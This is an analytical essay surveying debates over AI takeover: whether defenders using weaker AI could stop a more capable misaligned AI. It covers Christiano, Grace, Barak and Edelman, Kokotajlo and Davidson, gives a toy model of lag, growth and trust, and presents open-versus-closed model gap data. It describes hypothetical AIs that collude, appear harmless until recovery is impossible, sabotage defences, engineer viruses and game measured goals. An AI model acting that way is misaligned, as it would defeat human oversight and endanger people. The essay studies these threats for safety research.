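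Using up free energy slows an attacker that needs to grow, but it does much less against one that can do its damage without growing. Suppose a common operating system has 1,000 security holes that a superhuman AI could find, and the defenders' weaker AI finds and fixes 900 of them first. With a tenth of the openings left, the attacker will take over fewer machines and grow more slowly. But if one of the remaining 100 holes leads into a laboratory that makes viruses to order, the 900 repairs won't keep the attacker out.

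In his most direct challenge to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano expects AI to be able to suggest ideas, spot problems with them and propose changes well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he argues, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also thinks people could probably check this work. He grants that the problem would remain, since the AIs might fail to solve alignment just as people might.

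He says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. Two of his own views also make his picture less reassuring. In the first branch of his prediction, earlier AIs kill people in more mundane ways, which would be a takeover by weaker systems against a less prepared opponent. He also thinks AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in a few years, or even months. He puts less than a year between a world where AI only helps with research and one where armed robots are everywhere under AI control. Weaker AI would still come first on this schedule, but people might have only a few months to use it.

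### Clever plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman ask what an attacker would have to be good at, and they distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. A short-term goal leads to something that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design, a program or a won game of chess. A long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out. Their "short-term AI" is broader than tool AI because it includes systems that act on their own, such as those that drive cars or trade shares.

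Critics accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they deny that this is enough for a takeover. For a takeover to succeed, they argue, AI with long-term goals would also have to be the only powerful kind in several important fields, so that anyone without it would fall hopelessly behind. Otherwise, people could keep up by using AI with short-term goals. The attacker must be stronger than future humanity, they write, and future humans will have short-term AI to help them.

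A thought experiment compares two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is entirely AI. Both have superb engineers, so the second firm's only advantage is the AI in charge. The human executive can take advice from AI, but the adviser has to explain how each decision will improve something she can measure. For example, it might advise selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI executive can choose strategies that have no short explanation, just as the only justification for giving up a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. A firm following such a strategy would have to do so blindly, and would see the benefit only if it kept going to the end.

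Barak and Edelman think there is strong evidence that AI systems make excellent engineers, but little or none that elaborate strategies work outside games. They argue that the world is so chaotic that small unknowns grow over time until they make any forecast useless. Past that point, a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model.

Weather forecasting shows why extra skill can bring diminishing returns. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. A forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times more precisely gains about ten doublings (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024), so her forecasts stay useful for about twenty days longer. To gain another twenty days, she needs measurements a million times more precise than her original ones. Barak and Edelman claim only that business and politics are similarly sensitive to small differences, not that they are chaotic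 in the strict mathematical sense. If so, an attacker's extra intelligence helps least in the long-range planning that a takeover seems to require.

This limit on prediction is real, but it protects people less than it first appears to. A takeover might be quick. Yudkowsky's story lasts about a week, which is well within the range where a better forecaster has a large advantage. A schemer can also respond to events as they happen instead of predicting them all, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. And as a reader of the essay pointed out, an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so showing that most of them fail isn't enough.

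Their evidence from human careers is weaker. They cite army entrance tests in Sweden, where the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on cognitive ability and doctors about 1.2 above. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, roughly three standard deviations above average. But no profession they list scores near that level, including medicine, law and economics, which they think require considerable cognitive skill. The scores also cover only the narrow range of human ability.

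Critics also point to the difficulty of training AI systems on long tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good outcomes, but it gives little guidance when the reward comes only after many steps. If every step carries a 1 percent risk of a dead end, a system completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expected powerful systems to be trained on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text, and doubted that long-term goals would reliably grow out of such training. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. If GPT-3 were maximizing its total score for predicting its own output, it could write "blah" repeatedly, because after ten or so repetitions the next word is almost certain. It doesn't, because its training rewarded one prediction at a time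 on text that people had written.

Developments since 2022 have made the division harder to defend. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily on programming and mathematics, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The obstacle was evidently smaller than the arithmetic suggests, partly because a mistake in a program rarely makes the whole task fail, since the agent can notice it and go back.

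A day's programming may be short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense, since people can test the program when it is finished. But an agent that works through thousands of steps, sets its own subgoals and recovers from setbacks is practising skills that an attacker with long-term goals would also need. The line between short-term and long-term work was never sharp for people either. Another reader mentioned the mathematician Richard Hamilton, whose outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

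So task length is a poor guide to which side of their line an AI falls on. Whether people can check the work matters more, and that part of their argument has held up better. If the human executive's AI engineers can now work unsupervised for a day, her firm is stronger too.

### A standard that moves

Grace argues, without relying on chaos or any theory of planning, that "human level" is a moving target because the people an AI must outdo keep getting better tools. When she was writing, programs that generate pictures had just become widely available. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used one of these programs. If people always have the latest AI abilities as tools, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead in the tasks that matter.

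She argues that if the gap between AI agents and people with tools were smaller, AI systems would gain power more slowly and people would have more time to respond, for instance by subsidising human involvement in the economy. She doesn't claim that people with tools would beat AI agents.

She grants agents three advantages over a person with a tool:

1. **There may be no equivalent tool.** It might turn out to be impossible to train a system with certain abilities without producing an agent.
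2. **Agents know the final goal.** Every choice within a task can take the purpose of the whole into account, whereas a tool that handles one part doesn't know what the rest is for.
3. **Agents have a smoother connection to their own abilities.** A person who is quick at mental arithmetic uses it more often than someone who has to fetch a calculator.

Grace doubts that the third advantage matters much for important decisions. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but when she takes out a mortgage she has time to find a calculator. Grace can imagine large one-off tasks, such as advanced science, going mostly to tool AI, while agents do better at rapid dealings with people and in strategic situations that change quickly. But a fight is often such a situation. People might match an attacker in the laboratory and still lose to it during a cyberattack, because the attacker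 takes another server each time their AI pauses to consult a human.

The number of people an AI is compared with also matters. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, who was legendary for his intelligence, was one of them. Grace thinks an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might save a large share of the effort on a project like that but wouldn't make the other hundred thousand people unnecessary. She allows for an exception where the result depends on the single best mind. If no mathematician can solve a certain problem, an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass all of humanity by solving it.

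A reader of her post replied that these advantages only postpone the danger. If groups of people achieve more than individuals, there will eventually be groups of AIs too. If people are powerful because they use tools, AIs will also use tools and invent new ones. By the time AIs run their own companies, they will need other AIs' trust more than people's.

The reply is right that AIs can use tools too. An AI that had all the defenders' tools and was smarter than them should beat them if everything else were equal, and enough AI progress could make its lead arbitrarily large. But it would also have to get the tools, and though anyone can download a program, the owners of a chip factory or a missile battery may refuse to share it. Grace herself says that AIs might take power in the long run if nothing else changed, so she and her critic mostly disagree about how much people could do before then.

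### Is any AI smarter than people who use AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Grace in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue for measuring power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, which is poorly defined and doesn't fit on a single scale. People have gained power through technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense of the word, "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". They think human intelligence is special because people use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own.

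*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the claim is roughly true "by construction", because once the unit of comparison is a person plus AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person. The essay adds that AIs already use tools, and that they can absorb other intelligences more literally than people can. On power, it points out that even the most powerful people hire physicists, and that an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs.

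The definition also obscures a change in which AI people can use. People who can use an AI are at least as capable as that AI alone, because they could do whatever it recommended. In a takeover, though, that AI is working against them, and they have to rely on a weaker one. The first comparison doesn't show that people with the weaker AI can match the stronger one. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore holds where people control the best AI, but a takeover would put that control in doubt.

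They seem untroubled by the charge that their position is true by definition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from the same year, they call their worldview "almost tautological" but argue that it is worth stating because the superintelligence worldview contradicts it and can seem just as self-evident to the people who hold it. They also make claims that evidence could refute, such as a prediction that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections.

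The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered them in 2025 by comparing intelligence to size. A jumbo jet is larger than a human, even though size is also hard to define and a long thin snake is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether he was smarter than Einstein. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to end up so far ahead of people that subtle questions about human-AI teams stop mattering.

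The reply needs an extreme gap between the attacker and the defenders' AI, and it succeeds if there is one. Showing that the attacker is far above unaided humans doesn't establish that gap. A person might add very little to a contest between superintelligences, but most of the aided opponent's strength may come from its AI. An intelligence explosion inside a single company could produce such a gap. If several companies went through one a few months apart, whether the gap was wide enough would depend on how much an AI can gain in those months.

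The critics and the writers they answer assume these opponents:

| Author | Year | Opponent assumed | Reason given | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | 2008 | Civilisation as it exists at the time | A sudden jump leaves no useful weaker AI | One AI could win very quickly |
| Hanson | 2008 | A whole economy that is also improving | Tools need many small insights, and information leaks | One project is unlikely to take over |
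| Bostrom | 2014 | The rest of civilisation, including its AI | An intelligence explosion makes that AI irrelevant | The first superintelligence could dominate |
| Drexler | 2019 | People with superhuman AI services | Services arrive before or alongside agents | A prepared world could withstand a hostile agent |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | The best humans, without AI | Tasks that give power in today's world mark out the systems to worry about | Misaligned systems of this kind are dangerous |
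| Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | 2022 | People with no AI both useful and safe | Weak AI can't stop others, and strong AI won't side with people | A capable misaligned AI wins easily |
| Karnofsky | 2022 | People whose own AIs join the attack | AIs may share goals or coordinate | AIs of human ability could win by numbers |
| Christiano | 2022 | People whose research AI has already transformed | Slightly weaker AI comes first | Takeover is a serious risk, but Yudkowsky's story is unrealistic |
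| Barak and Edelman | 2022 | People with short-term AI | Chaos limits the value of long-range planning | Long-term AI gains no decisive edge |
| Grace | 2022 | People with state-of-the-art tools | "Human level" rises as tools improve | Loss of control may be slower and easier to prevent |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | People acting with the help of AI | Power comes from technology, which people use | No useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent |
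| AI Futures Project | 2025 | People far below the attacker | Self-improvement opens an extreme gap | Comparisons with human-AI teams stop mattering |
| *AI is Not Normal Technology* | 2026 | People with AI, facing AI that also uses tools | AIs can use tools and absorb other intelligences | Redefining intelligence doesn't make AI safe |

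## How can a change of opponent reverse the conclusion?

Grace had argued that the people an AI must outdo keep getting better tools. Within two months, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* with a case for existential risk ("x-risk") that avoids comparing AI with any particular person. Grace had discussed AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and they thought too much depended on the word "somewhat". They argue instead that people will, by default, keep building more capable systems, and that at some point one of these will be able to disempower humanity.

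They expect people to keep building more capable AI because some goals, such as ending all disease, are very hard to achieve. Competition makes other goals harder too. A political party might win an election with an AI that is very good at placing advertisements, and such an AI need not be dangerous. But once the other party has one too, winning takes a better AI. They argue that people will eventually want things that are harder to achieve than disempowering humanity, and that an AI capable of achieving them could also disempower humanity. They agree that nobody would knowingly build an AI that leads to disaster, but they worry that the methods for keeping AI aligned might work well up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

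Jenner and Treutlein's argument, like Yudkowsky's about capped AIs, works if the opponent's strength stays fixed. But in their election example, the party's task got harder when its opponent acquired AI. Disempowering humanity should get harder for the same reason. They do write that AI will be better at taking over the world than people are at defending it, but they expect most readers to agree and don't argue the point further.

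### A moving target

The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave made this objection in a comment on the post. He granted that some sufficiently capable AI could take over the world of 2022. But he called the capability it would need "a moving target", because people will get better at aligning and controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to keep others in check. He asked why this should end in a takeover rather than an economy where people own most of the property and AIs work for them out of self-interest.

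Gleave compared the AI to a soldier. For much of history, a soldier with a sword and shield was only slightly stronger than a civilian, and a small group of civilians could beat him. Guns, cannon and missiles have since made each soldier far more powerful. Extending that trend as Jenner and Treutlein extend theirs would imply that a single soldier could eventually take over the world, yet no soldier today could take over even a small city. The closest case is a military coup, which needs the support of a large part of the army. Many coups fail because people who are breaking their promises to the state find it hard to trust one another.

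The analogy works because weapons spread. A modern soldier can't conquer a city alone because the people who would stop him have modern weapons too. Gleave himself mentions a case where weapons had not spread, the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire, which began with 168 soldiers. Smallpox, a civil war and local allies helped the Spanish, but so did steel and horses, which the Incas lacked. An army whose weapons are five years out of date is much harder to defeat than one whose weapons are centuries out of date.

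Gleave thinks the dispute depends on whether AIs would collude by default. Copies of one system have much in common, but conspiracies are hard to organise, especially in secret. He notes that making AI more cooperative could therefore make people either safer or less safe.

"I agree that our response to part C doesn't address this well," Jenner wrote in a comment in *All of Erik Jenner's Comments + Replies*, referring to the part of Grace's post about how far AI would surpass people. He was still worried, however. He thinks collusion becomes fairly likely at some point, though he wasn't sure it was the most important issue. He also sees very little hope that AIs would keep working within human institutions in a fast takeoff, so the chance of a fast takeoff limits how reassuring Gleave's picture can be.

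He also expects AI to improve much faster than people get better at dealing with it, so a lot depends on whether AI can help keep other AI in check. In his view, that depends on how well certain methods of supervision work, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. He didn't think anyone yet knew how to make these methods work well enough.

Gleave replied that he was fairly sceptical of a takeoff lasting less than six months. But he feared that society might adapt too slowly even with years of gradual progress and clear warning. The threshold may well rise, but people could still lose if it rises too slowly.

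### A simple model of the race

A simple model shows how fast the threshold has to rise. It illustrates the logic, and none of its numbers is an estimate.

Call the leading AI's capability *A*, and suppose it doubles every *d* months. Call the capability of unaided humanity *H*, and suppose it stays the same. The defenders' best AI trails the leader by *L* months, during which the leader doubles *L*/*d* times, so the defenders' AI has capability *A* ÷ 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>. People can use only a share *w* of this, because they don't trust the rest or haven't put it to work. The defenders' total strength is:

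*H* + *w* × *A* ÷ 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

Suppose also that an attacker has to be *k* = 10 times as strong as the defenders to take over.

Against unaided humanity, the leading AI reaches the takeover threshold when *A* = 10*H*. A larger *k* would only delay this, because *A* keeps doubling and *H* doesn't. This is a simplified version of Jenner and Treutlein's argument.

Now suppose that people have AI six months behind the leader, that capability doubles every six months, and that people can use half of their AI's capability. Their AI is half as capable as the leader, so their total strength is *H* + *A*/4. When the leader reaches 100*H*, the defenders have 26*H*. The leader is then 100 times as strong as unaided humanity but less than four times as strong as the defenders. The ratio stays below 4 however capable the leader becomes, so an AI that would easily defeat unaided humanity can never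 defeat this opponent.

More generally, *H* matters less and less as *A* grows, and the ratio approaches 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> ÷ *w*. If this limit is no higher than *k*, the attacker never crosses the threshold. If it is higher, the attacker crosses when:

*A* = *kH* ÷ (1 − *kw* ÷ 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>)

A few cases show how much the result can vary:

| Opponent | Doubling time (*d*) | Lag (*L*) | Usable share (*w*) | Limit of the ratio | Threshold | Delay gained by having AI |
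|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided humanity | 6 months | none | 0 | no limit | 10*H* | none |
| Short lag | 6 months | 6 months | 0.5 | 4 | never crossed | permanent |
| Long lag | 6 months | 24 months | 0.5 | 32 | about 14.5*H* | about 3 months |
| Very fast growth | 1 month | 6 months | 0.5 | 128 | about 10.8*H* | under 4 days |
| Little usable AI | 6 months | 6 months | 0.1 | 20 | 20*H* | 6 months |

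When people's AI fails to block a takeover, it may delay it very little. With a two-year lag, their AI is only a sixteenth as capable as the leading AI, and they can use half of it. By the time the attacker crosses the threshold, this AI has added less than half of *H* to people's strength and delayed the takeover by about three months. If AI capability doubles every month, even with a six-month lag, people's AI delays the takeover by less than four days.

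The longest lag that people can tolerate is *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*kw*). If they can use half of their AI, this is about 14 months when capability doubles every six months, but only a little over two months when it doubles every month. The outcome depends on how many doublings fit into the lag, which is why writers who expect a fast takeoff see so little use in weaker AI. People can also be safe for years and then lose their protection. If the lag stays at six months while AI research speeds up, the leader can eventually pull far enough ahead to win once the doubling time falls below about 2.6 months.

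The share of their AI that people can trust matters as much as speed. If the lag and the doubling time are both six months, people must be able to use at least a fifth of their AI to keep the attacker from eventually crossing the threshold. If they can use less than a tenth, the attacker eventually crosses it however short the lag is. The share might be small because some of the AI might side with the attacker. The model treats AI that people can't use as idle, so it understates the share they need. If that AI joined the attacker, they would need to be able to use about 27 percent of their AI instead of 20.

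Nobody knows the right value of *k* either. If an attacker needs to be only three times as strong as the defenders, the opponent with the short lag is no longer safe and loses when the leader reaches 12*H*.

Humanity with weaker AI therefore blocks a takeover only for some combinations of lag, growth and trust. Gleave was right that the threshold for takeover moves, but to know whether an AI can reach it, we would need real figures for those three quantities. So far, researchers have tried hardest to estimate the lag.

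### One number for many abilities

The model's biggest simplification is to treat capability as a single number. Suppose the leading AI is three times as good as the defenders at breaking into computers, twice as good at persuasion and fifteen times as good at designing viruses. On average it is less than seven times as good, so the model would count people as safe. But an attacker can choose its method, and this AI would choose a virus because that is where its advantage is greatest.

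The value of *k* also depends on the kind of attack. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders have to protect many weak points but an attacker has to get through only one. This makes *k* low for some attacks, perhaps even below 1, in which case an attacker could win with less capable AI than the defenders have. Other attacks are much harder. An AI that needs to hold a power station against an army may need a very large advantage, because the army can keep attacking.

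In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) gives several reasons why good AI might fail to stop bad AI even if it were powerful. Attack may be easier than defence (a low *k*), people may not trust the good AI enough to let it act (a small *w*), and the good AI may lack resources. A society with the first two problems would need an extremely short lag.

The model may understate people's advantage in resources, though. They begin with nearly all of the world's factories, soldiers, money and computers, while an escaped AI has to steal, buy or build whatever it uses. We can represent this by letting *w* exceed 1, so that many copies of a weaker AI make up for some of its weakness. With *w* = 5, even the two-year lag gives a limit of 3.2, and the attacker never crosses the threshold. This assumes that more copies can replace better ones, which is true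 of searching a million programs for known faults but much less true of work that needs a single brilliant idea.

### When people have equal AI and more resources

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, while people control the other 99 percent and have AI that is just as good. He takes up an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, which divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the misaligned AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as it has, and people as a whole should keep 99 percent.

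The argument depends on each group doing as well as the AI, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. More precisely, he assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" a strategy just means copying it, so if the misaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and pay the profits into its owner's account.

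In the model, this is a lag of zero and a usable share of 1. The attacker could never be stronger than the defenders, even if it had as many resources as they did.

Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it might fail. He considers alignment failure the most important. If every powerful AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. He is less worried that people's values will drift over generations, or that institutions will escape human control and pursue aims of their own.

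Taylor's symmetry applies to gaining influence but not to destruction that one side can't threaten in return, an exception that matters especially for takeover. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, summarising the post in a comment, notes that a misaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equivalent threat because the AI may be less fragile. People who own 99 percent of the world's laboratories can still die of a virus made in the other 1 percent, and making the same virus themselves would not help them against an attacker without a body.

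The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem. People may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Suppose you are playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that it is getting into better positions than you are, but not how to do the same. Your only option would be to give every move to a program of your own and tell it to win. Dai sees a tension between keeping AI under its user's guidance and letting it compete at full strength. Barak and Edelman's human chief executive had the same trouble, since she could follow only advice her AI could explain to her.

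Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind could work out which resources were worth having without depending on its user. It would know everything misaligned AIs knew about this, and its user would want it to act on that knowledge. Dai answered that knowing your opponent is gathering better resources doesn't always give you a way to do the same while staying in charge. They did not settle the question, which matters for the aided baseline because supervision may put people at a disadvantage even when their AI is as intelligent as the attacker's.

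Shah also wondered how people would come to control 99 percent of the resources. In the scenarios that worry him most, people fail to solve alignment but deploy misaligned AIs anyway, and those AIs end up with most of the resources. Taylor's argument would then offer no reassurance because, as Christiano notes, a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the other way round. Shah could imagine the 99 percent case if takeoff was gradual, people had mostly solved alignment, and somebody then created a misaligned AI by accident or out of malice.

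Twenty-three readers of the post estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 28 percent. Most of them doubted that equal AI would be enough, but they were volunteers on an AI alignment forum, so their answers are weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

### Losing control without losing a fight

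Jenner told Gleave that he would probably base a short case for AI risk on another worry, that people might lose control even if no AI could ever overpower them. The AIs would kill nobody and would rarely break laws in ways people noticed. Humans would own the entire economy on paper but would find it increasingly hard to get the outcomes they wanted, and they might not realise this for a while.

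This scenario comes from the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, an AI can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works much less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to make people much better at reaching measurable goals, while progress on the others falls behind.

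For a while, the measurable goal is a fair substitute for the real one. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime may begin by preventing crimes. Later it may find that hiding its failures and suppressing complaints reduces the figure more easily. People can correct the measure when they notice, but as the system grows more complicated, they need AI to correct it, and they have to train that AI on a measurable goal too. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

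Stronger defenders don't solve this problem, because there may be no attacker to defend against. The AI does what people reward it for, so people will believe they can use nearly all of the AI. Better defensive AI might not help much either if people judged it by how safe they felt. Whether the result counts as a takeover is debatable. Carlsmith does not treat power that people hand over voluntarily as lost control, but in Christiano's story they hand it over because they rely on misleading measures.

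Gleave was not sure that such a world would be worse than the present one, because people already deal with entities smarter than they are, such as large companies and states, which sometimes trick them. He would still rather live in a modern economy than in the Stone Age, when people were more directly in control. But he agreed that humanity could lose much of what it might have achieved. Jenner answered that the benefits might rise and then fall, because optimizing harder for an imperfect measure can help at first and do harm later. AI that writes extremely persuasive advertisements, for example, might arrive together with AI that protects people from them and AI that writes honest reviews, but he couldn't say whether these would balance out.

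In the second part of his essay, Christiano describes how a slow loss of control could end in a sudden one. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake. As long as people could still recover from a widespread failure of their machines, such systems would do best by being useful and looking harmless, and people would rely on them more and more. Once recovery was no longer possible, the systems would have little reason to keep behaving well. The usable share of people's AI would then collapse just when they most needed it. In the example with the short lag, if the leading AI had reached 100*H* by then, its advantage over the defenders would jump from less than 4 to 100.

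## How far behind can the defenders' AI be?

People could lose even with AI they trust completely if that AI is too old. In the simple model of the race, how old it could be depended on how many times the leading AI's capability doubled during the lag.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks and notes how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computers.

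Mozilla puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed models and finds that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models' time horizons are 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74, times as long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so a model 4.4 months behind it would manage tasks of about 7 hours.

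If progress speeds up and the lag in months stays the same, the factor grows quickly. Each figure below is the leader's time horizon divided by the defenders':

| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 2.1 | 44 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 256 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 4.5 | about 1,900 |

Doubling the pace squares the ratio, and multiplying the pace by ten raises the ratio to the tenth power. The ratio doesn't measure fighting strength, since an agent that can do a two-day job isn't necessarily twice as hard to stop as one that can do a one-day job. But the difference between being three months behind and six, which hardly matters at the pace Mozilla measured, would matter a great deal to the defenders at ten times that pace.

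### A thirty-year lead in a few months

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, applied similar reasoning to nations. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he responded to a view he had heard several times, that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, so AI will develop much as industry did, with many projects advancing together and none able to dominate the rest. He accepted that takeoff might be gradual, or "soft", but denied that this rules out a decisive strategic advantage.

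Kokotajlo took soft takeoff to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a lead of 3 years at the slower pace, or 0.3 years at the faster one, could then be enough for a decisive advantage, because nations had gained such advantages from equivalent leads in the past. Either lead equals thirty years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. At the faster pace, a project less than four months ahead would be like a country with the weapons of 1900 facing one with the weapons of 1870.

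A naval battle in the American Civil War shows both the power and the limits of such a lead. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships, each about twenty years old, whose shot bounced off her armour. The next day a Union ironclad, the *Monitor*, fought her to a draw. Twenty years of progress were decisive only until the Union brought a ship of the same generation. The Confederacy also lost the war, partly because the Union had far more factories. A lead in one weapon is a much smaller advantage than a lead in everything, and Kokotajlo called his analogy one argument among many at best.

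Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the leader keeping its discoveries to itself. Suppose a discovery normally takes a year to reach rivals, through staff who change jobs, spies, or engineers who take the product apart. If research becomes ten times faster and leaks don't, the leader will be ahead by ten years of research at the old pace. If leaks also become ten times faster, rivals will learn of each discovery after about five weeks, and the leader will be ahead by only one year of research at the old pace, as before. The argument therefore fails if takeoff speeds up leaks as much as it speeds up research.

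In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that within a few months he had found an important flaw in one of the post's key arguments. He recommended leaving the post out of a review of the forum's best work of 2019 and offered an improved version of the argument.

AI could speed up leaks or slow them down. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a company whose AI accelerates its own research has strong reasons to guard that AI, but that foreign adversaries have strong reasons to steal it. A thief who copies a model's weights removes the whole lag at once. But a laboratory where AI does most of the research needs fewer people who know its secrets, and competitors can't hire its AI away as they could a human researcher.

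### Three months or six?

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The comments on his essay include an unusually precise disagreement about how far behind the defenders' AI can be.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, such as an engineered virus, and could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doubted that such a rival would be close enough behind. He feared that a friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would lose, because the stronger AI would either think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or find a way to sabotage the defences.

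He wrote that he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during an intelligence explosion. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, which he thought unlikely. Making an AI safe takes time that a company could have spent making it more capable, and he expected this to set a careful company back by more than three months. If he is right, it will be hard to find an AI that is both trustworthy and only slightly behind the leader, because the companies closest to the leader will tend to be the ones that took the least care.

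Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the speed of takeoff, replied that a six-month delay "seems fine" because an attacker would need years to build physical infrastructure. A superintelligence might design a better robot in an afternoon, but somebody still has to mine the metal, build the factory and connect it to power. An AI six months behind would catch up with the designs long before the factories were finished. He concluded that people should be much happier with a world in which only one laboratory solves alignment, and that this was a reason not to merge all the laboratories into one project.

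Kokotajlo and Davidson could agree on how fast AI research will go and still disagree about how far behind the defenders' AI can be. Kokotajlo assumes that a large lead in intelligence soon becomes a lead in power, while Davidson assumes that this first requires mining, manufacturing and construction, for which six months is a short time.

Some attacks need little construction. An AI could order a virus from an existing laboratory, as in Yudkowsky's story, without waiting for the years of construction Davidson describes. But if it killed most people before it had robots, nobody would be left to run the power stations it depends on. The need for infrastructure is therefore better protection against permanent loss of control than against a catastrophe, and it is no protection against an AI that misjudges what it needs.

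Kokotajlo's own scenario avoids the delay differently. By the time the AI attacks, people have already built most of what it needs, because the company that made it and the American government both trust it. In another comment, he argued that it wouldn't be enough for France to have a power grid and computers that no superintelligence could break into, because France would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones from factories in the United States and China.

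In that case the years of construction pass before anyone knows there is an attacker. Davidson's answer works if the defenders use those years to arm themselves. They will do that only if they suspect the leading AI or prepare routinely. Kokotajlo accepted that a slower timeline would leave more room for defensive technology. He also thought real events would probably be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single decisive strike.

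### The gap between closed and open models

Current gaps, measured in months, are close to the ones Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

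On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. This kind of lag grows by a day every day and drops when the next model appears, so a single figure depends heavily on the date. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

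The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and scored 323 to its 368. Ergo trailed by almost twice as many days as Kimi but by only about one and a half times as many points (45 against 31). On these figures, the most recent three months of lag accounted for more points than the three months before them. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show on a real scale how the same number of days can correspond to different numbers of points.

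Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, finds a similar gap on its own measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

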